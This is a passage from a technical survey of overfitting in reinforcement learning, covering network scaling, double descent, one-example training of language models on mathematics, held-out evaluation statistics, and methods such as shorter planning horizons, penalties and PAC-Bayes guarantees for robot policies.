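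The SimBa network scores higher than a plain one because it rescales each observation to a standard range, gives the input a direct route to the output so that each layer only adds a correction, and keeps the internal signals at a steady size. When both kinds of network were trained with Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated humanoid tasks, at sizes from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, the plain network's return fell as it grew, while SimBa's rose.

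The same increase in weights had opposite effects, which is hard to explain with any rule based on the number of weights. But the experiment doesn't show that the plain network overfitted, because the returns come from the training environments, with no separate test situations. A large plain network may simply be hard to train. The simplicity score also describes untrained networks. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from enlarging the part of the system that chooses actions, and in later comparisons they enlarged only the part that estimates values. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better value estimates rather than from searching a richer class of policies.

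*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) compares the value network's error on training data with its error on validation data. Larger networks had lower errors on both, with "no clear sign of classical overfitting". Smaller networks suffered most when each update used a large batch of data, as their training error fell while their validation error rose. However, a lower error in predicting values doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in return.

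### Double descent

In supervised learning, test error sometimes falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit every training example. Often there is then only one way to fit them all, noise included, and it may require extreme weights. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find one with more moderate weights.

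Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, found something similar in a method that estimates the values of states as a weighted sum of random features. Performance dropped suddenly when the number of weights was about equal to the number of states visited. They also derived formulas for the error in the limit where both numbers are very large, and these include the terms that cause the drop. They measured the Bellman error of value estimates for a given policy, so the result doesn't tell us how network size affects the return of a policy chosen to maximise return.

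Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks of five sizes on Frozen-Lake, a small grid game, and tracked the policy's entropy. Entropy is high when the policy's actions are random and low when it nearly always takes the same one. In the larger networks, entropy stayed high for a long time before falling, and in one case it rose again during the fall. Veselý and colleagues interpret the final fall as the second descent, towards policies that generalise better.

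Entropy is a weak substitute for a test score, because a policy can be completely certain and wrong. The small networks reached almost zero entropy within 2,000 episodes, and in their case the paper interprets this as a sign that the policy had got stuck in a local optimum. The paper calls its results preliminary and leaves tests on new environments to later work.

### One mathematics problem

Language models are the hardest case to explain by the number of training situations. Here the policy is the model, an episode is one written answer, and a training situation is one problem. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

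Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With the best problem they found, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 other mathematics problems, and from 17.6 to 35.7 percent on average over six tests. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6 percent on MATH500 and an average of 35.9 percent over the six tests.

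Training on most of the other single problems tested raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The two clear exceptions were a problem whose stored answer was wrong and one so difficult that the model almost never received a reward.

One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model's accuracy on it was close to 100 percent before step 100, but its average on the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. From about step 1,400, after more than a million attempts, its working on the sail problem mixed correct calculations with gibberish in several languages, a clear sign that it had overfitted its one training situation. The overfitting did little harm elsewhere. The model's answers to other problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it still solved 74 percent of MATH500.

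The reported scores are somewhat inflated by the optimizer's curse, because Wang and colleagues report whichever saved version of the model did best on the tests themselves. With 500 test problems, chance moves a score by about 2 points, so this selection can't explain a rise of 37 points, but it could easily affect the comparison between training on one problem and training on 1,209. The method also didn't save any data or computation overall, since they ranked the candidate problems by first training on all 1,209.

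How can one problem be enough? The model already knew most of the mathematics from pretraining, its earlier training on a large body of text. Before any reinforcement, 58 percent of its attempts at the sail problem ended in 12.7, which is more accurate than the stored answer of 12.8. Three further results suggest that much of the training brought out existing abilities:

- **Rewarding the format alone.** A reward for any answer the checking program could read, right or wrong, raised MATH500 from 36.0 to 65.4 percent when the sail problem was the only one in training. Rewarding the correct answer gave 72.8, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on correctness.
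- **Showing the problem without training.** Putting the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt raised the score to 59.0. For a larger version of the model it rose from 51.0 to 75.4, not far below the 79.2 that training achieved.
- **Training with no reward.** Twenty steps of encouraging more varied text, with no reward for anything, gave 63.4.

A second language model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. By that measure, accuracy rose from 35.8 percent before training to 74.6 percent after, so the gain didn't come only from putting known answers in the right place. But the original model often ended its responses in endless repetition, which can stop it from reaching an answer, and fixing that would also raise both figures.

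Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with other models and with logic puzzles. They chose the single example with the same selection method, using a mathematics problem for MATH500 and a puzzle for SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full training set |
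|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one example worked when the model could already solve many of the problems if given several attempts. On the unfamiliar puzzles, one example did not help, while a full training set made a large difference. The puzzle comparison is a little unfair because Qwen never solved the selected puzzle at first, so all its attempts earned the same reward, and the training method learns only from differences in reward between attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried training on single puzzles that the models sometimes solved. Accuracy rose on the training puzzle and on others of its type, but not on other types.

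Critics object that the test problems may have been in the pretraining data, in which case they weren't held out. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Llama. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes one hypothesis, that even random rewards help Qwen because they strengthen memorised solutions, and calls the findings on the subject conflicting. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that the gains from random or incorrect rewards were large for a Qwen model and weaker for two other families.

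Contamination can't be the whole explanation. On a set of puzzles about newly defined arithmetic operations, Qwen never completed a question word for word, yet training on one example raised its score from 27.2 to 69.2. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects worked even better.

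### What survives of the classical account

Selection bias still occurs at larger scale. In every game where experimenters controlled the number of levels, agents trained on few levels did far better on those than on new ones, and adding enough levels closed most or all of the gap. The theory can't predict how many levels are enough. The number was about 1,000 seeds in NetHack and 64,000 levels in the maze game, and in CoinRun it varied severalfold with the network's design.

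Networks with more weights do not always overfit more. This is consistent with the bounds, which limit how large the gap can get but do not predict its actual size, so a large network can still have a small gap. A useful prediction would have to consider which policies training is likely to reach from its starting point. PAC-Bayes bounds partly do this through their prior over policies.

Pretraining can be seen as supplying a very good prior, which also explains why the one-problem result doesn't refute the statistics. With n = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 1.22 even for a single policy fixed in advance, so one problem can't establish that any policy is good. The evidence that made Qwen good at mathematics was in its pretraining text. A controller that starts from random weights has no such evidence, so the number of training situations still matters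 a great deal for it.

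## How can overfitting be detected before a policy is used?

The most direct check is to run the chosen policy in new episodes. Because those episodes weren't used to choose the policy, their average return is an unbiased estimate of its true return. They have to start from new situations, because a policy that memorised its training situations could still do well in them. When training data is scarce, however, there are also few episodes to spare for testing.

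### What ten test episodes can show

If returns have a standard deviation of 1 from episode to episode, the average over ten test episodes has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A 95 percent confidence interval then extends 0.62 either side of the average, or 0.72 if the engineer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten episodes. A policy with a true return of 0.3 will average below zero in 17 percent of ten-episode tests. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side takes about 380 episodes.

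A test of ten episodes can still expose severe overfitting. In the earlier example, the best of a thousand worthless policies had an average training score of 1.02 over ten episodes. That score will lie above the test's confidence interval about nine times in ten. With only ten policies, the best training score averages 0.49, and the same test will detect the overfitting about one time in three.

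Withholding episodes also makes the choice of policy worse. Suppose a batch of 20 recorded episodes can score eleven policies, one worth 0.3 and ten worth 0, with independent errors. If the engineer uses all 20 episodes to choose, the good policy wins 44 percent of the time. Holding back ten reduces this to 31 percent, which costs an average of 0.04 in true return. The engineer gets an unbiased score in exchange, but not a much more accurate one. When ten policies are equally good, the winner's score on all 20 episodes is typically off by 0.37, mostly because of upward bias. The ten-episode test is typically off by 0.32, in either direction. (An engineer who can still run policies pays less, because only the winner needs the ten extra runs.)

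The test score is unbiased only for a policy chosen without it. If an engineer tests ten equally good policies on ten episodes each and keeps the one that scores best, its test score will be too high by 0.49 on average, just as a training score would be. Engineers usually avoid this by choosing between policies on a held-out validation set, then using a separate held-out test set once, at the end. Adjusting the reward or the network after every look at the test score causes the same problem, because it is also a way of selecting on that score.

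### Splitting a small dataset more than once

Offline reinforcement learning often requires validation data for choosing an algorithm and its settings, such as network size. A single split into training and validation data can easily lead to a poor choice. Suppose only two of 200 recorded episodes contain a high reward. A random split into halves puts both in the same half about 50 percent of the time. Then either the training data contain no example of success to learn from, or the validation data contain none to help identify a good policy.

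Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, prove that there are tasks where this happens with substantial probability and the resulting loss is large. Their remedy is to repeat the split:

1. Divide the episodes at random into two halves.
2. Train every recipe on one half and score the resulting policies on the other, using an off-policy estimator.
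3. Repeat with new random halves, five times in most of their tests.
4. Average each recipe's scores and pick the recipe with the highest average.
5. Retrain that recipe on all the episodes.

In the example with two valuable episodes, the chance that all five splits put them in the same half is only 3 percent.

Five-fold cross-validation, a more familiar method, divides the data into five parts and scores policies on each part in turn, after training on the other four. Each evaluation therefore uses only a fifth of the data, which is often too little for off-policy estimators. With only one validation episode, the self-normalised estimate is W·R/W = R, so every policy with a positive weight gets the same score. The table shows the true return of the final policy on four of the eight datasets.

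| Dataset | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sepsis treatment, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Simulated sepsis, partly observed, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Simulated tutoring, 200 students | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot transport task, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

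On some of the other datasets the methods hardly differed. The advantage over a single split also shrank as the number of simulated patients rose from 200 to 5,000. With few patients, policies retrained on all the data did significantly better than those trained on half of it.

Averaging over more splits reduces the chance variation from how the data is divided, but not from which patients are in the dataset. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't accurately score the final policy, because no episodes remain to test it. The winning recipe's average score is a poor substitute. Picking the highest of as many as 540 noisy averages tends to make it too high, while using policies trained on half the data tends to make it too low.

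### Choosing among the policies visited in training

A learner that collects its own episodes produces a long sequence of policies, and later ones are not always better. Software libraries usually return either the last policy or the one with the best recent training returns. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with using separate validation episodes to choose a policy. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds per task, and estimated every policy's true return by running it from 500 fixed start states.

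The training-based rule averaged the returns from the 50 most recent training episodes. The validation rule averaged the returns from five extra episodes, always from the same five starts, and ran these checks often enough to add about 20 percent overhead to learning. The final comparison used 500 other starts.

Validation picked a better policy than either alternative in about 66 percent of comparisons and tied in 8 percent. Its advantage was greatest when performance had fallen far from its peak. Excluding ties, its choice beat the last policy every time in those cases, compared with 66 percent of the time when the fall was small. But the simpler rules were often adequate. In 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage, the median policy they chose achieved at least three quarters of the possible improvement over the worst policy visited.

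Training returns were a poor guide to the true return. When the true return dropped, the training estimate often fell late or too little, whereas the validation estimate followed it closely. Overfitting is one possible cause, because the learner has just used the same episodes to update the policy. But the last 50 training episodes may also come from several earlier versions of the policy, and they begin from different starts and include the random actions that the learner takes to explore. In two tasks, averaging more training episodes made the estimate worse, probably because it brought in older policies. The experiment doesn't separate overfitting from these other causes.

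Five validation episodes ranked the policies surprisingly well. The rank correlation with the 500-start estimate averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. (This covers whole training runs, including the poor early policies, so it probably overstates how well five episodes can separate the best few.)

Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend validation with a limit on the resources it uses, and suggest that the last policy is good enough when performance hardly falls during training. They chose five episodes and a 20 percent limit because these settings worked best on the same seven tasks, so other tasks may need different ones. The final score also needs to come from new episodes, because the winning validation score is the highest among many policies tested on the same five starts, which makes it prone to selection bias.

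### Comparing the gap with random play

Even an accurate estimate of the gap doesn't show whether the policy learned anything. A policy that ignores its observations has nothing to memorise, so it does equally badly on training and new levels. The networks that Keshari trained on Miner scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled their actions, with a gap of 1.55. When they always took the most probable action, the gap was only 0.61, but they scored 0.60 on new levels, which is worse than random play (1.17).

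Keshari therefore recommends running a random policy on both sets of levels, which takes only minutes, and reporting its scores beside the gap. If F is the score of random play on each set, the gap splits into three parts:

gap = (training score − F on training levels) − (test score − F on new levels) + (F on training levels − F on new levels).

On Heist after 8 million steps, the policies that sampled their actions scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new levels, a gap of 1.54. Random play scored 3.54 on training levels and 3.15 on new ones, so the policies beat it by 0.88 on training levels and fell short of it by 0.27 on new ones. The remaining 0.39 of the gap was the difference between random play's two scores. Overfitting can't explain that part, because random play learns nothing. It may reflect which levels and episodes were in each sample.

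The sampled policies clearly beat random play on new levels in five of the eight games. The results for two others were inconclusive after correction for multiple tests, and Heist showed no sign of transfer. The training runs were short and used one algorithm, so longer training might change the count.

Random play is also a very weak baseline. Keshari notes that the best constant action, or a policy trained without observations, would be a stricter comparison. In Dodgeball, the trained policies beat random play but did no better than the reference score for a policy trained without observations. The Reacher controllers that did no better than a motionless arm would probably have failed a similar test.

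Test results can depend as much on how experimenters choose actions and levels as on the policy itself. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found eleven that test on new levels. All eleven sample actions from the policy, but nine do so without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Six of them report a running average over several versions of the policy instead of testing one fixed version. In one comparison between two network designs, changing only the draw of new test levels moved the p-value from 0.028 to 0.27. The remedy is to fix the policy, the action rule, the random draws and the statistical tests before looking at the results.

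### Estimating the loss with rival policies

A held-out score measures how good a policy is, but not how much better another policy could have been. Muratore and colleagues try to estimate that difference with an algorithm called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment). It builds on an idea from Mak and colleagues, who compare a candidate decision with the best decision for a fresh sample, and adapts it to robot learning. A domain is again one setting of the simulator's physics.

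1. Draw a set of domains and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a new set of domains. Starting from the candidate's weights, train a reference policy on the new set. Do this 20 times, with different domains each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference's own training domains, with the same start states and sensor noise for both. Subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
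4. If a difference is negative, look for another reference policy that does better in that domain. If none beats the candidate, set the difference to zero.
5. Average the differences. Then draw 1,000 random samples from them with replacement, each as large as the original set, and record each sample's mean. This is the statistical method called the bootstrap.
6. Calculate an upper bound on the loss as twice the original average minus the 5th percentile of the 1,000 means.
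7. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of domains and go back to step 1.

For example, if the average difference is 40 and the 5th percentile of the resampled means is 32, the bound is 2 × 40 − 32 = 48. With a threshold of 50, training would stop.

The comparison deliberately favours the reference policies, because it tests them and the candidate in domains that only the reference policies trained on. If the optimiser works perfectly, simulation optimization bias therefore makes the average difference, in expectation, at least as large as the true loss. The overestimate is largest at the beginning, when each reference policy trains on a single domain.

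This check uses most of the simulated data. The initial settings assign five domains to the candidate and one to each of the 20 reference policies, so only a fifth of the data trains the policy that the engineer will use. Muratore and colleagues accept this because training one policy on all the data would leave no estimate of its loss.

SPOTA was tested on a cart-pole and a ball-balancer, a plate that two motors tilt to keep a ball at its centre. The final bounds were 55.14 for the cart-pole, below its threshold of 60, and 46.42 for the ball-balancer, below its threshold of 50. Each step earns at most 1 point and an episode can last 2,000 steps or more, so the bounds are a few percent of the highest possible return.

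In simulation, physical parameters were changed one at a time, and each policy was run 360 times at every setting. Policies trained with SPOTA and EPOpt, which both vary the physics during training, kept their performance over a wider range of ball masses, friction levels and delays than PPO policies trained on one standard setting. None of the policies was sensitive to the radius of the cart's drive wheel.

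On hardware, each policy had 40 runs on the ball-balancer, five from each of eight ball positions, and ten runs on the cart-pole. The policies trained on varied physics usually worked without further training. The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed in all but two ball-balancer runs and in every cart-pole run.

These results are good evidence for varying the physics but weak evidence for the loss estimate, because EPOpt has no such estimate and also transferred in most cases. The experiments don't compare hardware performance after high and low bounds, so they don't test whether the bound predicts that performance. The 50 hardware runs per method also used only two machines, and so only two real settings of the physics.

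The most serious weakness is that PPO may find only locally optimal policies, which are better than similar policies but not the best available. Suppose the candidate balances the ball clumsily and no small change to its weights helps. The reference policies start from the same weights, so training may not improve them either. The differences will then be close to zero and the bound will be low, even if a much better policy exists. An optimiser that changed nothing would produce a bound of exactly zero and stop after one round.

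Step 4 has the opposite effect, because removing negative differences raises the average. But it can't reveal a better policy that none of the 20 training runs found. Muratore and colleagues suggest calculating the reference policies with methods from control engineering, which would need equations for the system and a suitable form of reward. They also note that the estimate assumes the real machine's physics falls within the simulated range.

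The stopping rule also raises the chance of accepting a poor policy. The bound is meant to hold with about 95 percent probability in any one round, but training stops at the first round where the bound is low enough. If every candidate in ten independent rounds were too poor, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 40 percent. Testing the final candidate once more, against new reference policies, would avoid this.

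### Bounds from a few robot trials

Tests on the real machine avoid the simulator's errors, but they are slow. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, reliably distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

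*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) recommends a method that gives a lower bound on the success rate instead of a single estimate. In its standard form, the bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5 percent chance. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the bound is the solution to p²⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.86. The paper uses a slightly tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 38 successes in 50 trials, a raw rate of 76 percent, *Physical AI* quotes a lower bound of 64.1 percent.

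The trials must be independent and take place under the same conditions, and their number must be fixed beforehand, because continuing until the results look good invalidates the bound. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test for comparing policies, which allows early stopping because it remains valid however often the engineer checks the results. It needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials.

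Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy on a few objects in both reality and simulation, and on many more in simulation alone. Their estimate of the real score is

average simulated score on all objects + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired objects.

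If the simulated score averages 0.70 and the robot scores 0.10 lower than in simulation on the paired objects, the estimated real-world score is 0.60. A confidence interval around this estimate accounts for the limited number of pairs.

The main test used a robot arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and then had to pick up other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90 percent interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over a quarter more real data. However, each real score averaged five attempts, so 60 objects required 300 robot runs.

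The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which objects the policy will handle poorly. In this test the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another test, with a different policy, it was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help, because subtracting an unrelated simulated score only adds noise. The guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional objects come from the same source. Badithela and colleagues took the additional ones from a separate collection of 3D models, after removing types that had no real counterpart. If those models were easier to grasp on average than the paired objects, the correction wouldn't remove the resulting error.

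All the bounds for single policies assume that the engineer chose the policy before the trials. An engineer who tests ten policies and keeps one that never failed has to divide the 5 percent error allowance among all ten. If the chosen policy succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, this division lowers its guaranteed success rate from 86 to 77 percent.

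## What reduces overfitting when more data cannot be had?

A learner that can't get more episodes can reduce overfitting by searching fewer policies, training on artificial variations of the situations it has, or keeping its old policy until the evidence for a new one is strong. These methods, like nested policy classes and penalties on poorly covered actions, replace missing data with an assumption, and they can do harm when the assumption is wrong.

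### Planning less far ahead

A planner that uses a model fitted to scarce data may choose a policy whose high score comes from the model's errors. Lowering the discount factor γ, so that distant rewards count for less, can reduce this risk. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61 percent of its value when γ = 0.99, but half a percent when γ = 0.9.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that lowering the discount factor γ in effect gives the planner a smaller policy class. For fixed rewards, this class contains every policy that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the class contains just one policy (barring ties), and errors in the estimated transitions can't change it. As γ rises, the class gains policies and loses none. In a task with ten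 states and two actions, it generally contains at least 256 of the 1,024 policies when γ is close enough to 1.

Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some environment, because a slower environment can offset the longer horizon. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 in one environment. In a slower version, the state stays the same with probability 8/9 at each step, whatever the action, and otherwise changes as before. Planning at γ = 0.9 in the slower version ranks all policies the same way as planning at γ = 0.5 in the original, so the same policy is optimal.

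The planner uses γ, but the engineer judges the policy by the task's own discount factor, γ_eval. With n samples of every state–action pair and rewards between 0 and R_max, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γ_eval − γ) · R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √(log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and |Π_γ| is the number of policies in the set. The term before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness, which vanishes at γ = γ_eval. The term after it is the cost of trusting the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

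One experiment tested planning with a discount factor γ below the one used for evaluation, γ_eval = 0.99. It used 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The planner had between 5 and 50 recorded episodes, each with ten random actions. The γ that gave the lowest loss averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the number of episodes.

### Why performance rises and then falls

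Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the argument to any restricted policy class Π. Write V̂ for a policy's return in the learned model, π* for the best policy of all and ρ for the best policy in Π. A planner that picks the policy in Π with the highest V̂ has

loss ≤ [V(π*) − V(ρ)] + 2 · max over π in Π of |V̂(π) − V(π)|.

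Loosening the restraint adds policies to Π. The bracket can only fall, because the class may gain a better policy, but the maximum error can only rise. In an invented example, a small, a medium and a large class have brackets of 30, 10 and 0 and doubled errors of 4, 12 and 40. The totals are 34, 22 and 40, so the medium class has the lowest bound. With sixteen times as much data, the errors fall to about a quarter and the totals become 31, 13 and 10, so the large class has the lowest bound.

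Arumugam and colleagues tried two other restraints. One was to plan as if a fraction ε of all actions will be random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to details of the model. On similar random environments, the results almost mirrored those for the discount factor: intermediate values of ε worked best, and the best value fell as data increased. The researchers suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon by making distant states less predictable.

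Using a smaller policy network also reduced overfitting in Lunar Lander, a task in which a controller fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. Policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units were trained in a model fitted to 40,000 recorded episodes, and the results were averaged over 40 runs. Returns in the model kept rising with network size, but returns in the real task fell beyond about 250 units.

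Data were not scarce in that experiment, which used 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, or 8 million steps in total. The larger policies were probably fitting systematic errors in the model, which had only two layers of 32 units, and more data of the same kind might not have helped. Constraining the policy can therefore help even when the sample is large.

The bounds are a poor guide to how much restraint to apply. Arumugam and colleagues calculate that, for the random environments, the discount bound favours the full γ of 0.99 only after more than 900,000 samples of every state–action pair. With 25 samples, about what 50 episodes provide, the bound on the loss is almost 100, the largest possible, while the average losses in these experiments were below about 5.

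Jiang and colleagues chose the discount factor γ by three-fold cross-validation, which came close to the best fixed value at every data size they tried. They warn that a model estimated from a small validation set may look less random than the real environment and so make short-sighted policies seem better than they are.

A shorter horizon fails when the important rewards are far away. Suppose the learner can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 20 steps. The delayed reward is worth 8.2 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.8, and the learner wrongly takes the immediate reward at any γ below about 0.89. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate. The horizon can also vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based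 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it according to how much model error builds up around each state, and reports more efficient learning than its baselines.

### Penalising the policy

Tamar and colleagues penalise policies for concentrating probability on too few actions. At each step, the penalty is λ times a measure of how concentrated the action probabilities are. This measure is lowest when all actions are equally likely.

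A single decision between two actions illustrates why this helps. Let d be the first action's average advantage over N training tasks, and p the probability of choosing it. Without a penalty, the best p is 1 if d is positive and 0 if it is negative, so one task can reverse the policy. With a penalty of λ(p² + (1 − p)²), the best p is

½ + d/(4λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dropping one task from the sum changes d by at most 1/N and p by at most 1/(4λN).

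This insensitivity to any one training task is called stability, and it limits the generalisation gap. If a policy trained without a particular task is nearly identical to one trained with it, the two earn similar returns on that task. The task is new only to the policy trained without it, so performance on training tasks must be close to performance on new ones.

The argument is harder for tasks with many steps, because the return is not a convex function of the policy. Tamar and colleagues prove that the penalised objective still gets worse at least in proportion to the squared distance from the optimal policy. From this they show that leaving out one task changes the penalised cost on any task by at most κ/(λN), where

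κ = 2D²C²T²|A|,

C is the highest cost of a step and T is the number of steps. The guarantee depends on a constant D such that, under the same policy, no history of states, actions and costs is more than D times as likely in one task as in another. If a new task can lead to states that the training tasks never reach, D is infinite and there is no guarantee. Even when every history is possible in every task, D can grow exponentially with T. If the probabilities of single steps differ by a factor of 2, D can reach 1,024 after ten steps.

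A different version of the theorem avoids D by assuming a finite number of tasks, none of them too rare. For 100 equally likely tasks with ten steps, two actions and costs between 0 and 1, the bound at 95 percent confidence and with the best λ falls below the largest possible loss only after about 13 million draws. That is far more than it takes to see every task. The theorem explains why a penalty can help, but it is no use for deciding how many tasks to collect.

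The penalty also reduces performance, by up to 2λT under the bound, because it makes the policy act partly at random even where the right action is clear. Tamar and colleagues ran no experiments, and their theorem covers only the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which takes too much computation to find in most tasks. The theorem also does not cover penalties on a network's weights, such as the one that helped the racing drones.

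### Guarantees from a finite set of environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used the PAC-Bayes penalty to get a usable guarantee for robots. Write P₀ for the prior, which the engineer fixes in advance, and P for the distribution that the learner chooses and from which the robot draws its policy. With costs between 0 and 1 and N independent environments, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

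expected cost on new environments ≤ average training cost + √([KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)] / 2N),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner minimises the right-hand side, and Majumdar and colleagues then compute the final guarantee from a tighter form of the same inequality. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that typical reinforcement learning violates the basic theorem's assumptions of bounded losses and independent data. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem of dependent steps by counting each environment, with the whole episode in it, as one data point.

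Their main test was a simulated vehicle that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings. The class contained 50 steering rules, the prior was uniform, and the confidence level was 99 percent. They measured the actual success rate on 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
| 500 | 86.5 | 91.6 |
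| 1,000 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| 10,000 | 90.4 | 91.7 |

These guarantees are much tighter than the other bounds in this section. An engineer who tested a finished policy on 100 additional environments and saw nine crashes could guarantee a success rate of about 82 percent at the same confidence, so the method's guarantee from training data alone is about as strong as one from a separate test set. The policies hardly improved beyond 100 training environments, which suggests that a class of 50 rules left little room for overfitting.

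A richer class of policies gave a slightly better policy but a weaker guarantee. With ten adjustable weights and 100 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 77.6 percent and the actual rate was 92.5 percent.

The evidence that the penalty improves the policy comes from a simulated robot arm that learned to grasp 2,000 objects with a neural network. It grasped 82.0 percent of 1,000 new objects, against a guarantee of 70.6 percent. A similar network trained without the penalty grasped about 78 percent. Chance in the choice of test objects could account for a point or two of the roughly four-point difference between the networks, and Majumdar and colleagues report only one network of each kind. The networks also differed in how they set their weights, which could also have affected the result. The one trained with the penalty drew its weights at random, while the other always used the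 same weights.

After training in simulation, the steering method also succeeded in 18 of 20 flights on a real drone. The 88.6 percent guarantee applies only to new simulated environments, and 20 flights are too few to confirm it for real ones.

If the new environments come from a different source than the training environments, the engineer has to supply a limit on how much the two sources can differ. Majumdar and colleagues trained on mostly small obstacles and tested on larger ones, with a limit of 0.0819 on the divergence between the two sources. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent and the actual rate was about 91.8 percent. Unlimited training data would raise the guaranteed rate only to about 83 percent, because the guarantee has to cover the worst shift within the limit.

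The guarantee holds for any prior, but a poor prior makes it loose. Majumdar and colleagues suggest building the prior from a physics model or from human demonstrations. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes growing use of PAC-Bayes in robotics, both to certify policies and to train them. For reinforcement learning specifically, *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) says that earlier work had used PAC-Bayes to design training losses without rigorously measuring how tight the guarantees were.

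### Varying the training situations

Varying the few available training situations can also reduce overfitting. Random noise in the actions disrupts memorised sequences, as sticky actions did in the Atari games. Image augmentation shifts, crops or recolours the policy's input images so that incidental details no longer predict the right action. Physics randomisation varies masses, friction or delays in a simulator.

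Image augmentation assumes that altering an image leaves the right action unchanged or changes it in a known way. Mirroring a picture of the cart and pole reverses the correct push, so a learner that flips the picture but keeps the recorded action learns the wrong response. Random recolouring is harmless when colour doesn't affect the right action, but it can badly harm a policy that has to obey traffic lights.

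Altered copies of the training data also add variety only in the features that the engineer chose to alter. A robot that has practised in five rooms has seen only five layouts, however many kinds of simulated lighting the engineer adds.

Randomising the physics requires the engineer to know which quantities vary and over what range. If the range is too narrow, the real machine may fall outside it, but if it is too wide, the policy has to compromise to handle conditions it will never meet, much as a single catapult setting chosen for both Venus and Mars is ideal for neither.

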